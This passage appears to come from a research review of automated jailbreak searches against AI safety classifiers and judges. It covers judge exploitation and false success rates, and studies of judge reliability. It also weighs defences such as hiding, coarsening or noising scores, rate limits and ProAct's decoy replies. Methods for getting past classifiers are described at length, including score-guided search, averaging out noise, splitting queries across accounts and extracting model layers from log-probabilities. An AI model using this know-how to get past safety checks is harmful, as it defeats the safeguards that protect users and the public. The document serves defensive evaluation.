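The rise from 3 to 26 doesn't isolate the effect of the score either, because it compares a single attempt with the best of up to 300. If every blind attempt had a 6% chance of clearing any given request, a dozen attempts would clear about half of the requests (1 − 0.94^12 = 0.52). Some requests are clearly much harder than others, so a blind search would need more attempts than that, but it might still have cleared many of the 26. Kanwat's experiment didn't include a search that picks at random from the same material and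 uses only the classifier's decision to clear or block each attempt. Such a search would show how much safer hiding the score makes the classifier.

Kanwat also didn't pass the cleared requests on to a target model, which might have refused many of them. Even so, the result is a warning against relying on tests that use a fixed set of attacks. The hardened classifier stopped about 99% of such a set, but an attacker who could see its score got past it almost every time within 300 calls per request. OpenAI's moderation service allows that many calls for free, subject to a rate limit.

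## When the search fools the judge instead of the model

An automated attack keeps whatever replies its judge scores highly. Some are harmful, but others score well only because the judge is wrong about them, which is called judge exploitation. The attacker may not intend or notice it. For example, the repeated string that raised the score against StruQ came out of ordinary training.

### How a search collects a judge's mistakes

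Suppose a target model refuses every harmful request, and a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies as successful attacks. An attacker makes 1,000 attempts at one request and gets 1,000 harmless replies. If the judge's mistakes are independent, it flags about ten of them, and the chance that it flags at least one is

1 − 0.99^1000 = 0.99996

Researchers usually count a request as broken if the judge flags any reply to it. With 1,000 attempts per request, they would therefore report a success rate of almost 100% against a model that never complied. With 69 attempts, the rate would be about 50%.

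A real judge's mistakes are only partly independent, because they depend on both the subject of the request and the wording of each reply. If they depended only on the request, a judge might wrongly flag every reply to 1% of requests and no replies to the rest. The false success rate would then stay at 1%, however many attempts the attacker made.

The damage also depends on how often the attack really works. A judge's precision is the share of the replies it flags that are harmful. Suppose the same judge catches every harmful reply. If 100 of the 1,000 replies are harmful, it flags those and nine harmless ones, so its precision is 92%. If only one is harmful, it flags that one and about ten harmless ones, so its precision is 9%. False successes are therefore a bigger problem in tests of well-defended models than in tests of weak ones.

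The same thing happens with graded scores. Let each reply's score be S = H + E, where H is the real harm and E is the judge's error. If H and E are independent and follow bell curves with variances σ_H² and σ_E², then on average the fraction

σ_H² / (σ_H² + σ_E²)

of the top reply's lead over a typical reply is real harm. With equal variances, half the lead is real and half is error. A longer search still finds more harmful replies in this case, but their harm rises only half as fast as their scores. The outcome is worse if the judge occasionally makes very large errors, because these can fill the top of the ranking and crowd out the harmful replies.

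### Sampling against a judge and training on it

The simplest search, best-of-N sampling, collects N replies and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N makes the scorer's errors easier to find, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the effect with reward models in 2023. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes their finding that optimizing hard against an imperfect reward model, whether by sampling or training, can eventually make replies worse by a better standard.

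*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this for sampling, with 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts. The researchers treated one reward model's scores as the "true" scores and trained less accurate models to imitate it. When they selected the reply that an imitation scored highest from a growing pool, the true score of the selected reply sometimes rose and then fell. The fall was steeper when the imitation had been trained on noisy or scarce data. The "true" scores came from a model and measured general quality instead of harm, but an attacker who samples against a safety judge uses the same procedure of generating many replies and keeping the one with the best score.

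Sampling finds only the mistakes that already occur. If one reply in 10,000 fools the judge, an attacker who samples needs about 10,000 replies on average to find one, and as many again to find the next. Training on the judge's score changes the attacker, so a mistake that earns a reward becomes more common in the next round. The attacker may then produce the same mistake on requests it never trained on.

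Training against an imperfect judge can still find real harm. Limbach and colleagues, who trained their attacker on StrongREJECT's scores, had one author read up to 100 flagged replies per attack without knowing which attack had produced them. They then estimated the true success rate as

(1/B) Σ [1 − (1 − p)^K]

B is the number of requests, K is the number of flagged replies to a given request, and p is the share of flagged replies that the reader confirmed. If p is 0.5, a request with one flagged reply has a 50% chance of being a real success, and a request with four has a 94% chance. This correction lowered the success rates, most of all on the model hardened with Circuit Breakers, but the trained attacker still clearly outperformed the untrained one. Incoherent replies also became rarer during training, so the attacker was not simply learning to elicit gibberish that the judge misclassified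 as harmful.

The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes on a single request are independent. If the judge made the same mistake on all four replies, the chance of a real success would still be 50%, so the corrected rates may be too high where a judge repeats its mistakes.

### Judges that barely beat a coin

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found that judges are far less reliable on the output of attacks than earlier tests had suggested. They ran five attacks on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 requests from HarmBench. People labelled 6,642 of the replies from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted scores of 3 or higher as harmful.

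They compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges on a selection of replies that was half harmful and half harmless, so a coin flip would be right 50% of the time. AEGIS was right 51% of the time, Llama Guard 3 54%, JailJudge 56% and the HarmBench classifier 59%. Moving the threshold for a "harmful" verdict would not have helped much. On replies from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

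However, people labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. The researchers did this because most attempts fail and paying people to read thousands of refusals would have used up the budget, but it removed the easy cases. Suppose an attack yields 900 plain refusals, which a judge always classifies correctly, and 100 doubtful replies, which it classifies correctly 55% of the time. Its accuracy is 95.5% on all thousand replies but 55% on the doubtful hundred. The near-chance results come from a sample like the doubtful hundred. They are useful for deciding whether a flagged success is real, but they are weak evidence of how well a judge sorts ordinary replies. The sample also excludes any harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed.

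Schwinn and colleagues give the 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the sample and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. These percentages appear to be swapped, because 1,437 is 22% of 6,642, and they also write that labels became rarer as the level of harm rose. StrongREJECT was therefore right about only 22% of the replies it flagged in this sample, which is arguably more striking than the coin-flip result. An overly strict standard for harm probably doesn't explain this, since the labellers were told to count a reply as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work.

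These false positives can change which attack looks best. The study's version of best-of-N tried up to 10,000 slightly and randomly altered versions of each request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision.

That correction probably lowers best-of-N's success rate too much. Multiplying by precision assumes that each request counted as broken has only one flagged reply, but thousands of attempts often produce several. At a precision of 22%, one flagged reply has a 22% chance of being a real success, while ten have a 92% chance of including at least one if the errors are independent. Schwinn and colleagues make a similar calculation and advise researchers to collect several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. The attack's reported rate was surely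 inflated, but the correction method may partly explain its fall to last place.

Two of the study's other conclusions are also weaker than they look. Schwinn and colleagues compare attacks that use a judge's feedback with attacks that don't, and they put PAIR in the second group, along with GCG and plain repeated requests. But elsewhere they describe PAIR as refining its inputs with feedback from a safety judge, so the comparison is muddled. They also found that replies from late in an attack were no more harmful than early ones, but they looked only at flagged replies. An attack can improve by getting more flagged replies without making each one more harmful.

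### Why other tests find accurate judges

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies, both selected without using any judge's verdicts. On the first set, 400 replies including refusals, StrongREJECT matched the human labels on 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier on 88.3%. JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best at 92.3%.

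The second set had 330 replies and no outright refusals, and StrongREJECT did even better on it, with 93.0% agreement. So leaving out refusals isn't enough to bring a judge down to chance. Filtering by a judge's verdict is much more severe, because it keeps every harmless reply that fooled the judge and drops those that didn't.

Mu's figures imply that StrongREJECT flagged about 80 replies in the second set as harmful and was correct on 65 of them, a precision of 81%, compared with 22% in Schwinn and colleagues' sample. Some of the gap may arise because Mu gave StrongREJECT's written rubric to a newer 27-billion-parameter model, while Schwinn and colleagues used the small fine-tuned scorer. But much of it is probably the effect shown in the 1,000-reply example. A judge with a modest error rate looks precise on a few hundred replies when many are harmful, but imprecise after a search through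 thousands of mostly failed attempts.

A judge can also agree with people often and still be mediocre. The judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, agreed with people on 85.5% of the second set, but a program that never flagged anything would have agreed on 78%. A third of the replies the judge flagged were harmless.

Gao tested the HarmBench classifier on 596 replies, each labelled by three people. It caught 97.4% of the harmful replies with a precision of 83.5%. The three small chat models had similar or better precision, between 81% and 94%, but missed far more of the harmful replies. Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, which would reduce a rate of 50% to about 42% for the HarmBench classifier.

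However, a precision measured on one set of replies may not hold on another. About 45% of Gao's replies were harmful, and the published figures imply that the classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. If only 1% of the replies had been harmful, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 6%. The true figure for a well-defended model would probably be higher, because most of its harmless replies would be plain refusals, which are easy to recognize. But a researcher can't know the precision on a new test without having people label some of the new replies.

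### Eight judges on the same replies

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, found through a search in June 2025, to see where researchers get their standards of harm. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left it to the judge, and 23 gave none. In many papers, then, whoever wrote the classifier or the judge's instructions effectively decided what counted as a successful attack.

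The team then applied eight judges to the same 2,080 replies from two attacks on two Llama models. One author labelled the 1,040 replies to the first attack, GCG, by hand. By these labels, GCG succeeded on 4.2% of requests against Llama-2-7B and 5.0% against Llama-3-8B, while the judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight judges rejected 918 of these 1,040 replies and accepted ten. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 hand-labelled successes.

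Some disagreements were about what counts as harm. The HarmBench classifier did not flag 14 Llama-3 replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news, that the author counted as successful attacks. Others were plain errors. OpenAI's moderation model flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that the author considered harmless, and a simple check for refusal phrases identified 32 of them as refusals, mostly to requests about bombs or other weapons. An attacker guided by this model could be rewarded for getting the target to refuse while mentioning a bomb.

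The choice of judge could even reverse which model appeared more vulnerable. Attacks succeeded more often against Llama-2 than Llama-3 under the HarmBench classifier (4.4% against 1.9%), but less often under OpenAI's model (3.5% against 7.7%). The human labels showed no clear difference. The cutoff for success also mattered: under one judge that rated replies from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if ratings of 3 and above counted, but 1.3% if only 5 did.

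Large differences held up much better when the judge changed. The second attack, which altered the target model's internal workings, had a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG's, depending on the judge. A gap this wide is very unlikely to be a judge's mistake. The human labels are a less certain guide to the smaller differences, because they came from one person and covered only GCG.

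The HarmBench classifier appears in all five human comparisons, which makes it possible to see how much its apparent quality depends on the replies.

| Test | Replies people labelled | Classifier's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | All replies to one attack, mostly refusals | 97.4% |
| Wu and colleagues | Top-scoring replies from a search guided by another grader | 94.5% and 91.5%, for two readers |
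| Gao | A mixed set, 45% harmful | 90.1% |
| Mu | A sample from five attacks, with refusals | 88.3% |
| Schwinn and colleagues | Replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, half of them harmful | 59% |

The highest agreement rate, from Wan and colleagues' test, is the least impressive. The classifier found only 27 of the 48 real successes, and a program that labeled every reply a failure would have matched the author's labels 95.4% of the time.

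### Who pays for the mistakes

An attacker wastes queries when the search exploits a judge's mistakes, and some defences try to cause such mistakes. But attackers can recover from them in a way that researchers often can't, because an attacker usually needs only one working result and can check the best candidates by reading them.

At the 22% precision in Schwinn and colleagues' sample, an attacker reading flagged replies in random order would find a harmful one after about five, on average. In the original example, with one real success among 1,000 replies, the judge cuts the reading from 1,000 replies to about 11. A judge this imprecise would badly distort a published success rate, but it would still save the attacker most of the reading. Reading the top results helps only if they include a real success, and an attacker that has trained on a judge's mistakes for many rounds may have none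 left.

Checking a response by hand also requires knowledge of the subject. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can program can tell whether a piece of code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. Someone asking for help with a weapon may be unable to tell a working method from a plausible wrong one. Checking by hand is thus least reliable for the requests where a false success would waste the most effort. Labellers, including Schwinn and colleagues', often count compliance without testing whether the help would work, so published success rates can also overstate the danger for these requests.

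False successes distort researchers' comparisons of attacks and defences. An attack that makes more attempts gives the judge more opportunities to err, so it can look better than a more efficient rival. A defence that produces strange replies may look weak if the judge mistakes them for harm. Readers can't detect either problem from the final success rate alone.

A judge can also miss harm, which makes a model look safer than it is. According to *Know Thy Judge* (2025), changing the style of replies can raise the share of harmful ones that a judge misses by up to 24 percentage points. Gao added harmless text to harmful replies without changing the harmful part. For each of the three chat models used as judges, at least one addition reversed the verdict on between 57% and 100% of the harmful replies the model had caught, though some of these figures rest on very few replies. The HarmBench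 classifier changed its verdict on only 3.4%, but an attack that used its weights fooled it on 21 of 30. Two people checked 80 of the reversed cases and, after settling their disagreements, judged all 80 still harmful.

Like an attacker, a developer who adjusts a model until a judge stops flagging its replies is searching against the judge, and may end up with harmful replies that the judge misses.

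### Separate judges and human readers

The usual safeguard is to guide the search with one judge and grade the results with another. If each judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly flag only one harmless reply in 10,000. The second judge would wrongly flag, on average, 0.1 of the ten false successes in the original example.

Judges share many mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues looked at replies that three of their four judges had got wrong. If the judges erred independently, the fourth would have been right about as often as usual, between 51% and 59% of the time. It was actually right only 17% to 30% of the time. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. A second judge therefore removes mistakes that only the first makes, such as AEGIS's flagging of empty replies, but many shared mistakes remain. Averaging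 several judges has the same limitation, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier evidence that combining reward models reduces exploitation without ending it.

Researchers also should not use the second judge to select replies. If they collect 1,000 finalists and report any that the second judge flags, they are searching for its mistakes as well. The result is least biased when the first judge chooses one reply per request and the second judge grades only that reply.

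Wu and colleagues met this condition in their blind human check. The HarmBench classifier and two human readers graded replies only after the harm grader had picked the top one for each of 100 requests on each of two models.

| Target model | Classifier | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 78% | 80% |
| Llama-2-13B | 62% | 63% | 65% |
| Both | 71% | 70.5% | 72.5% |

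The agreement on individual replies rules out the possibility that the totals match only because many errors cancel out. The figures imply that each reader confirmed about 95% of the replies that the classifier had flagged. With 200 replies, the overall rate has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the search clearly found many harmful replies. This is much better than the 22% for StrongREJECT in Schwinn and colleagues' sample. The two studies used different judges. Wu and colleagues also showed the classifier only one reply per request, and both target models complied often, so there were few harmless replies for it to misclassify.

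The human check doesn't cover the study's headline figures, which count the best of 25 replies per request. Taking the best of 25 raised the attack success rate, as scored by the classifier, from 71.9% to 89.2% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 52.7% to 81.5% on Gemma-3-12B. Many of the extra successes may be genuine, because an attacker with 25 good candidates should do better than one with a single candidate. But the classifier also had 25 chances to make a mistake on each request. In the human check, it counted roughly one in nine of the replies that readers considered harmless as successful attacks. If such mistakes were independent, 25 harmless replies would produce at least one false success about 95% of the time. The mistakes surely aren't independent, so the effect must be smaller, but only human readers could tell how much of the increase is real.

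To measure a judge's precision, people need to read a random sample of the replies it flagged in the same test, because precision depends heavily on the attack and the target model. Estimating missed harm requires a second sample, drawn from the replies the judge passed as harmless. Limbach and colleagues and Schwinn and colleagues both skipped this second sample. In a hard test, harmful replies are so rare among those the judge passed that a reader might go through hundreds to find one. Only 13 of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed used any human annotation.

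## Coarsened, noisy and withheld scores

A company that runs a safety classifier can choose how much of the score to show. It can coarsen the score by reporting fewer distinct values than the classifier computes, for example four bands instead of a probability. It can add noise, which changes each reported score by a random amount. Or it can withhold the score, so an attacker sees only whether a request got through.

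The argument for these measures has four premises:

1. An automated search needs to know which of two failed attempts came closer to working.
2. The classifier's score shows this.
3. The attacker has no good substitute for the score.
4. Searching with verdicts alone costs more than the attacker can afford.

If all four premises are true, a company can stop automated attacks by hiding or blurring the score. But each premise is true of only some products.

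### When an attacker needs the score

An attacker doesn't need to rank its failed attempts if blind attempts often succeed, as they did against Qwen3-8B. Blind attempts should succeed far less often against a good production classifier, so an attacker is more likely to need that ranking there.

Some scores are poor at ranking an attacker's failed attempts. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) and *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) both study classifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. These classifiers' scores cluster near 0 and 1, and *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* argues that this leaves too few values in between for setting a strict threshold. Rounding also leaves an attacker with fewer distinct values. For example, 0.9990 and 0.9999 both round to 1.00, although the classifier estimates that the first text is ten times as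 likely to be harmless as the second. OpenAI's moderation service returns 16 decimal places, which would show the difference.

Withholding scores probably does more to protect a classifier than to protect the target model's own refusals. If the target model writes a refusal, the attacker can grade it with a private judge instead. A classifier's block gives that judge nothing to grade, so the attacker needs a surrogate or an attack prepared on another system, like the one McKenzie and colleagues tested.

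### What coarsening removes

Answers from a judge or classifier usually carry fewer bits than their format allows, because most attempts at a harmful request get similar scores. Suppose 90 of 100 attempts score 1.00, nine score 0.99, and one scores 0.00 and gets through.

| What the company reports | Possible values | Most bits per answer | Bits per answer in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with two decimals | 101 | 6.7 | 0.52 |
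| Four equal bands | 4 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Flag | 2 | 1 | 0.08 |

Here the bands are no more informative than the flag, because all 99 failures fall in the top band. The probability shows which nine failures scored slightly better, and a search could continue from those. Coarsening therefore removes most of the useful information in this case, even though four bands could in principle carry twice as much information as a flag.

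Bands work less well when scores are spread out, because the attacker can still see small changes near the edge of a band. Suppose the top band starts at 0.75. If a text scores 0.76, an edit that lowers the score by 0.02 moves it into the next band down, and the attacker sees the improvement. For a text that scores 0.95, an edit has to lower the score by more than 0.20 to change the band. Five bands added so few queries in the puzzle with the hidden 20-bit string because the attacker could see scores cross the edges.

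A company can also set the edges of its score ranges so that every blocked request gets the same value and only allowed requests get finer ones. An attacker's search works by comparing blocked attempts, so this would hide the ordering it needs, though the finer values could still help someone train a surrogate. This is hard to do when customers set their own thresholds, because each customer blocks at a different score.

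### Noise and averaging

Random noise hides a small improvement from an attacker who asks once, but an attacker who asks repeatedly can average it away. Suppose two candidates differ by 0.01 in their true scores, and the company adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every answer. If the attacker averages n answers for each candidate, the standard error of the difference is

0.1 × √(2/n)

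The true difference of 0.01 equals two standard errors when √(2/n) = 0.05, so the attacker needs n = 800 queries per candidate, or 1,600 to compare the two. In general, n = 8(σ/Δ)², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Δ is the true difference. Doubling the noise quadruples the number of queries. At the original noise level, an improvement of 0.1 takes only eight queries per candidate.

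An attacker may not need this much certainty. With one query each, the better candidate gets the better score about 53% of the time, and with 100 queries each, about 76% of the time. A search can tolerate some wrong choices, so the attacker probably needs far fewer than 800 queries per candidate.

Researchers have studied this trade-off mostly in image classifiers, where attackers make small changes to a picture so that the classifier misidentifies it. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) found that random noise was an effective defence against attackers making a realistic number of queries. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, object that a determined attacker can average over the noise or make more queries. These findings are compatible, since noise increases the number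 of queries an attack needs and some attackers can make that many.

Noise can hurt honest customers more than attackers, because honest customers usually request only one score per text. If a customer blocks every text that scores above 0.80, a text with a true score of 0.75 gets blocked 31% of the time under the same noise. The company can protect its own decisions by using the true score internally and adding noise only to the score it reports, but customers who act on the reported score still make these mistakes.

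Repeating a query is useless if the same input always gets the same noise. A company can arrange this by computing the noise from the text and a secret key. The noise then misleads the search much as a judge's errors do. Among 100 equally good candidates, the best reported score will be about 0.25 too high on average.

If a text gets the same noise every time it is scored, an attacker can't average the noise away by resubmitting the text. The attacker can still average over many slightly different versions of it, if each version gets its own noise and has nearly the same true score. The company could prevent this by giving similar texts similar noise, but then the noise largely cancels out when the attacker compares two similar texts, which is the comparison a step-by-step search makes most often.

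Adding noise to the verdict is riskier than adding it to a reported score. *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2022) points out that changing the labels an image classifier returns takes heavy noise, which makes the classifier much less accurate. Its defense adds noise only to uncertain cases near the decision boundary. In a safety classifier, these cases include many of the harmless requests most at risk of a false alarm.

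A noisy verdict can also give an attacker more information than a steady one. Suppose a classifier adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each score before comparing it with the threshold. It blocks a request that scores 0.1 above the threshold about 84% of the time, and one that scores 0.2 above it about 98% of the time. By repeating each request and counting the blocks, an attacker can estimate how far its score is from the threshold. Without the noise, the classifier would block both requests every time, and the attacker couldn't tell which was closer. Some of the repeated requests would also get through.

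### Answering only some of the time

A company can also answer at random. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, analysed this defence for a different problem, in which an attacker asks a model several harmless-looking questions and combines the answers into something dangerous. They measure the leak by how far the attacker's belief in the correct answer to the dangerous question rises:

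leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

If the attacker's belief in the correct answer rises from 25% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × log2(0.9/0.25), or about 1.7 bits. Unlike mutual information, this measure excludes anything the attacker learns about harmless conclusions.

Their defence adapts randomised response, a technique that survey researchers use to protect people who answer sensitive questions. The system returns the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty reply. If L is the most that one unprotected answer could leak on average, and ε is the most the company will accept per query, then

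t = ε / L

or 1 if L is already below ε. Over k queries, the total leakage is at most kε, plus a term for any dependence between the answers. Glukhov and colleagues also show that, if the safe replies are useless to honest users, the system's usefulness falls to a fraction t of what it was.

This guarantee can require withholding almost every answer. Suppose a company wants 100 queries to leak no more in total than one unprotected answer could, and the answers are independent, so the extra term is zero. Then ε is L/100, t is 1%, and the system leaves 99 out of 100 questions unanswered. The company must also know L, the most that one unprotected answer could leak, given any possible question and anything an attacker might already believe. L would be very hard to calculate for a real model.

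A classifier could use the same method to report its score only some of the time. If it reported a score with probability t = 10%, an attacker would need about ten times as many queries to collect the same number of scores, and honest customers would get a score for one request in ten. The formal guarantee wouldn't directly apply, because Glukhov and colleagues' theorem assumes a fixed set of questions, whereas a guided search chooses each query after seeing earlier answers.

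They also derive a more general limit on any defence that bounds leakage in this way. An honest user can learn a lot only if what they want to know differs from what the attacker wants to know, or if the answers lead the attacker towards harmless conclusions. Classifier scores are a hard case for such defences because a developer whose harmless request was blocked and an attacker whose harmful request was blocked both want to know which changes lower the score.

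### What happened when OpenAI restricted log-probabilities

Companies have already faced a similar choice over log-probabilities, which show the probability a language model assigned to each possible next word. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used them, with OpenAI's permission, to copy the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. They estimated that copying GPT-3.5 Turbo's final layer would cost under $2,000.

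The attack combined two features of the interface: one returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely words, and the other, called logit bias, let customers make chosen words more or less likely. Together they let the researchers work out the model's internal value for every word in its vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues also developed versions of the attack for interfaces that returned less information.

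| What the interface showed | Queries per value | Precision of the recovered values |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of the top five words | 0.25 | 23.0 bits |
| Log-probability of the top word only | 1.0 | 6.1 bits |
| Only which word the model chose, from many | 3.7 | 18.0 bits |
| Only whether one word beat another | 10.0 | 7.2 bits |

Removing log-probabilities didn't prevent an accurate attack, but it raised the number of queries needed per value about fifteenfold, from 0.25 to 3.7. Carlini and colleagues' lower bound for any attack of the same precision on that interface is about three queries per value, so an attacker could not do much better.

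The increase was modest partly because the model's choice of word was still informative. A customer could adjust about 300 words at once, so the choice could carry up to log2(300) = 8.2 bits, compared with at most one bit for a safety flag. The last row of the table is therefore a closer match for a flag. In that row, the attack took 40 times as many queries as with full log-probabilities and was far less precise.

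The precedent is an imperfect guide for two other reasons. The researchers were measuring fixed numbers, while a jailbreak search looks for an input that works. They could also adjust each word's likelihood by an exact amount, but it is hard to predict how an edit will change a safety classifier's score.

Carlini and colleagues considered several defences, all of which would have made the service worse for honest customers. Removing logit bias would have broken products that use it to keep a model's output in a required format. They also simulated adding noise that stayed the same whenever a customer repeated a prompt. More noise made the stolen layer less accurate but would also have made the model's outputs less useful.

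After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the reported log-probabilities, and Google also changed its interface. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer dates the change to 3 March 2024 and explains that logit bias still influenced the output. The customer had used the two features together to track the probabilities of a few chosen words, and asked for a workaround. According to another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, OpenAI began to show 20 log-probabilities instead of five at about the same time, so most customers got more information than before even though the cheap attack was closed off.

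The remaining values still leak some information. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues needed only the 20 values from a single call to identify the number format in which a model computes its outputs. They found that GPT-4 used a 32-bit format and GPT-4o a 16-bit one. The format is much less sensitive than a layer of the model, but OpenAI probably didn't mean to reveal it.

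OpenAI's reasoning models don't return log-probabilities for their reasoning. Requesting log-probabilities from a GPT-5 model can produce an error saying that reasoning models don't support them, as a customer reports in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. Security may not be the reason, since OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns only generally that newer reasoning models may support different settings. But customers have lost a useful signal. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one asks for another way to score confidence. Another, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, wanted to use log-probabilities to check how sure the model was of its classifications, and had to turn reasoning off to get them.

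### Searching with a flag alone

Returning only verdicts also did not make an automated search impractical in a direct test. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2026, reports that a search using only a yes-or-no flag defeated two leading classifiers. The search took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifier and about 800,000 against OpenAI's, and it raised many flags on accounts that were exempt from bans.

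Whether this is practical for an attacker depends on how many queries the company allows. At one query per second, the two searches would take about eight and nine days. At 1,000 queries per day, each would take roughly two years. Against an attacker with enough time and money, withholding the score therefore protects a classifier only if something else, such as rate limits or bans, restricts the number of queries.

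Withholding scores can still help. Javeri and colleagues note that attacks on image classifiers usually need fewer queries and succeed more often when they can use scores. The same is probably true of safety classifiers, though the size of the difference is uncertain. Kanwat's search with scores used at most 300 calls per request, but it attacked a different classifier and had an easier goal, so the ratio between the two figures would be meaningless. A good test would be to run the same search on the same classifier with and without the score. If withholding raises the number of queries needed from hundreds to hundreds of thousands, a company has far more chances to notice the attack.

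### What hiding the score costs honest users

Scores let customers send doubtful cases to a person. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* measures the benefit for ResponseGuard, a text and image classifier that gives its verdict without reasoning first. Its error rate was 17.2% across all cases, but 5.5% when it kept only the half where its confidence was highest and referred the rest. The referred half must have had an error rate of about 29%, so reviewers would get the cases where they could help most. A customer who saw only a flag could refer cases at random, but the error rate on the rest would stay at about 17.2%.

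The company could offer a third answer, "unsure", alongside "harmful" and "harmless". This would keep much of the benefit of a detailed score while revealing less, but it would also show an attacker when a request was close to the boundary. It would be safer for the company to refer unsure cases for further review itself and tell the user only the final decision. The company would then need more reviewers or a slower second classifier, and users might have to wait.

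Customers also use scores to set thresholds. A children's education service may want to block far more than a service for crime novelists, and neither can choose a sensible threshold if it sees only flags based on someone else's threshold. A company could instead offer a few preset levels of strictness. An attacker who could switch between presets could use them to work out which band a score falls in, so the company would have to limit how often a customer can change level.

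A user who appeals a block has a weaker claim to the exact score. They need to know which rule the request supposedly broke and to have someone reconsider the decision. A reviewer can see the score without disclosing it. But a refusal that gives no reason makes it hard to write a useful appeal, and many users with harmless requests will probably give up.

Withholding scores hurts outside auditors more than users. With flags alone, auditors can measure how often a classifier misses harm or raises false alarms at its current threshold, but not how close it came to making more mistakes. The weakness of Kanwat's hardened classifier, for example, became obvious only when a search had access to the score. Withholding scores from auditors makes this kind of weakness harder to find without making the classifier stronger. Log-probabilities can also be useful to auditors. With Zhang and colleagues'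 method, for instance, outsiders could detect that a company had switched a model to a less precise number format without announcing it.

### Different access for different people

A company can avoid some of these drawbacks by varying how much score detail each group sees. Ordinary users might see only a refusal, approved developers might see score bands, and auditors might see full scores under contract. Google already restricts one of its filter settings to selected customers.

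This works only if attackers can't easily get a higher level of access. They can open developer accounts, steal them or buy access from someone else. They can also split a search across many accounts so that each stays within its limit. Carlini and colleagues discuss this problem for limits on log-probability queries. To enforce such a limit, a company has to record queries across all its customers, which creates a privacy risk.

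Delaying scores could also help, because a guided search needs each score before it can choose the next attempt. If customers received their scores once a day, a search with 300 successive steps would take most of a year, although an attacker could shorten it by testing many candidates each day. Developers choosing a threshold could usually wait a day, but those who route each message as it arrives would still need immediate scores or have to let the company do the routing.

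A common objection to these defenses is that security shouldn't depend on secrecy. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A classifier that is safe only while its scores are hidden doesn't meet this standard, and scores can leak through a stolen account or a new interface feature. Carlini and colleagues doubt that companies can completely hide a model's internal values in the long run, because customers want them and attackers can often infer them by other means.

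But cryptographers also hide unnecessary signals. They responded to Bleichenbacher's attack by making servers react in the same way to well-formed and badly formed padding. Once that signal is gone, an attacker still has to break a cipher that experts have good reason to think is very hard to break, whereas a classifier with a hidden score may still have many weaknesses that a longer search would find. Companies should therefore test their classifiers against attackers who can see the full score, and then withhold the score in the product anyway. A classifier that does badly in that test needs more work, even if it looks strong to outsiders.

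## Misleading answers and monitoring across queries

Instead of hiding the signal an attacker gets from a score, a company can falsify it by sending replies that only look like successful attacks. It can also make the signal harder to collect by watching for the long run of queries that a search needs and acting against the accounts that send them.

### Fake successes

An automated attack usually stops when its judge reports a success. ProAct, a defence that Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, tries to make the judge report one too early. The team released it in October 2025 and revised it the following February. It has three steps:

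1. A language model checks whether the target model has refused. If it hasn't, the user gets the reply unchanged.
2. If the target has refused, a second model writes a decoy, a harmless reply on the same topic that looks harmful. This model sees only a short summary of the request, so it is less likely to write something dangerous by accident.
3. A judge reads the decoy. If the decoy doesn't convince the judge, the judge's reasons go back to the second model, which tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

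Many of the decoys claim to contain encoded instructions, followed by symbols that decode to nothing useful.

The third step is the attacker's own loop of proposing, scoring and revising, with the defender running it. Let J(r) be 1 if the attacker's judge calls a reply r harmful, and H(r) be 1 if the reply really is harmful. ProAct looks for replies that maximize the average of

J(r) × (1 − H(r))

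This product is 1 only when the judge labels a harmless reply as harmful. ProAct deliberately causes these errors, which attackers otherwise encounter by accident.

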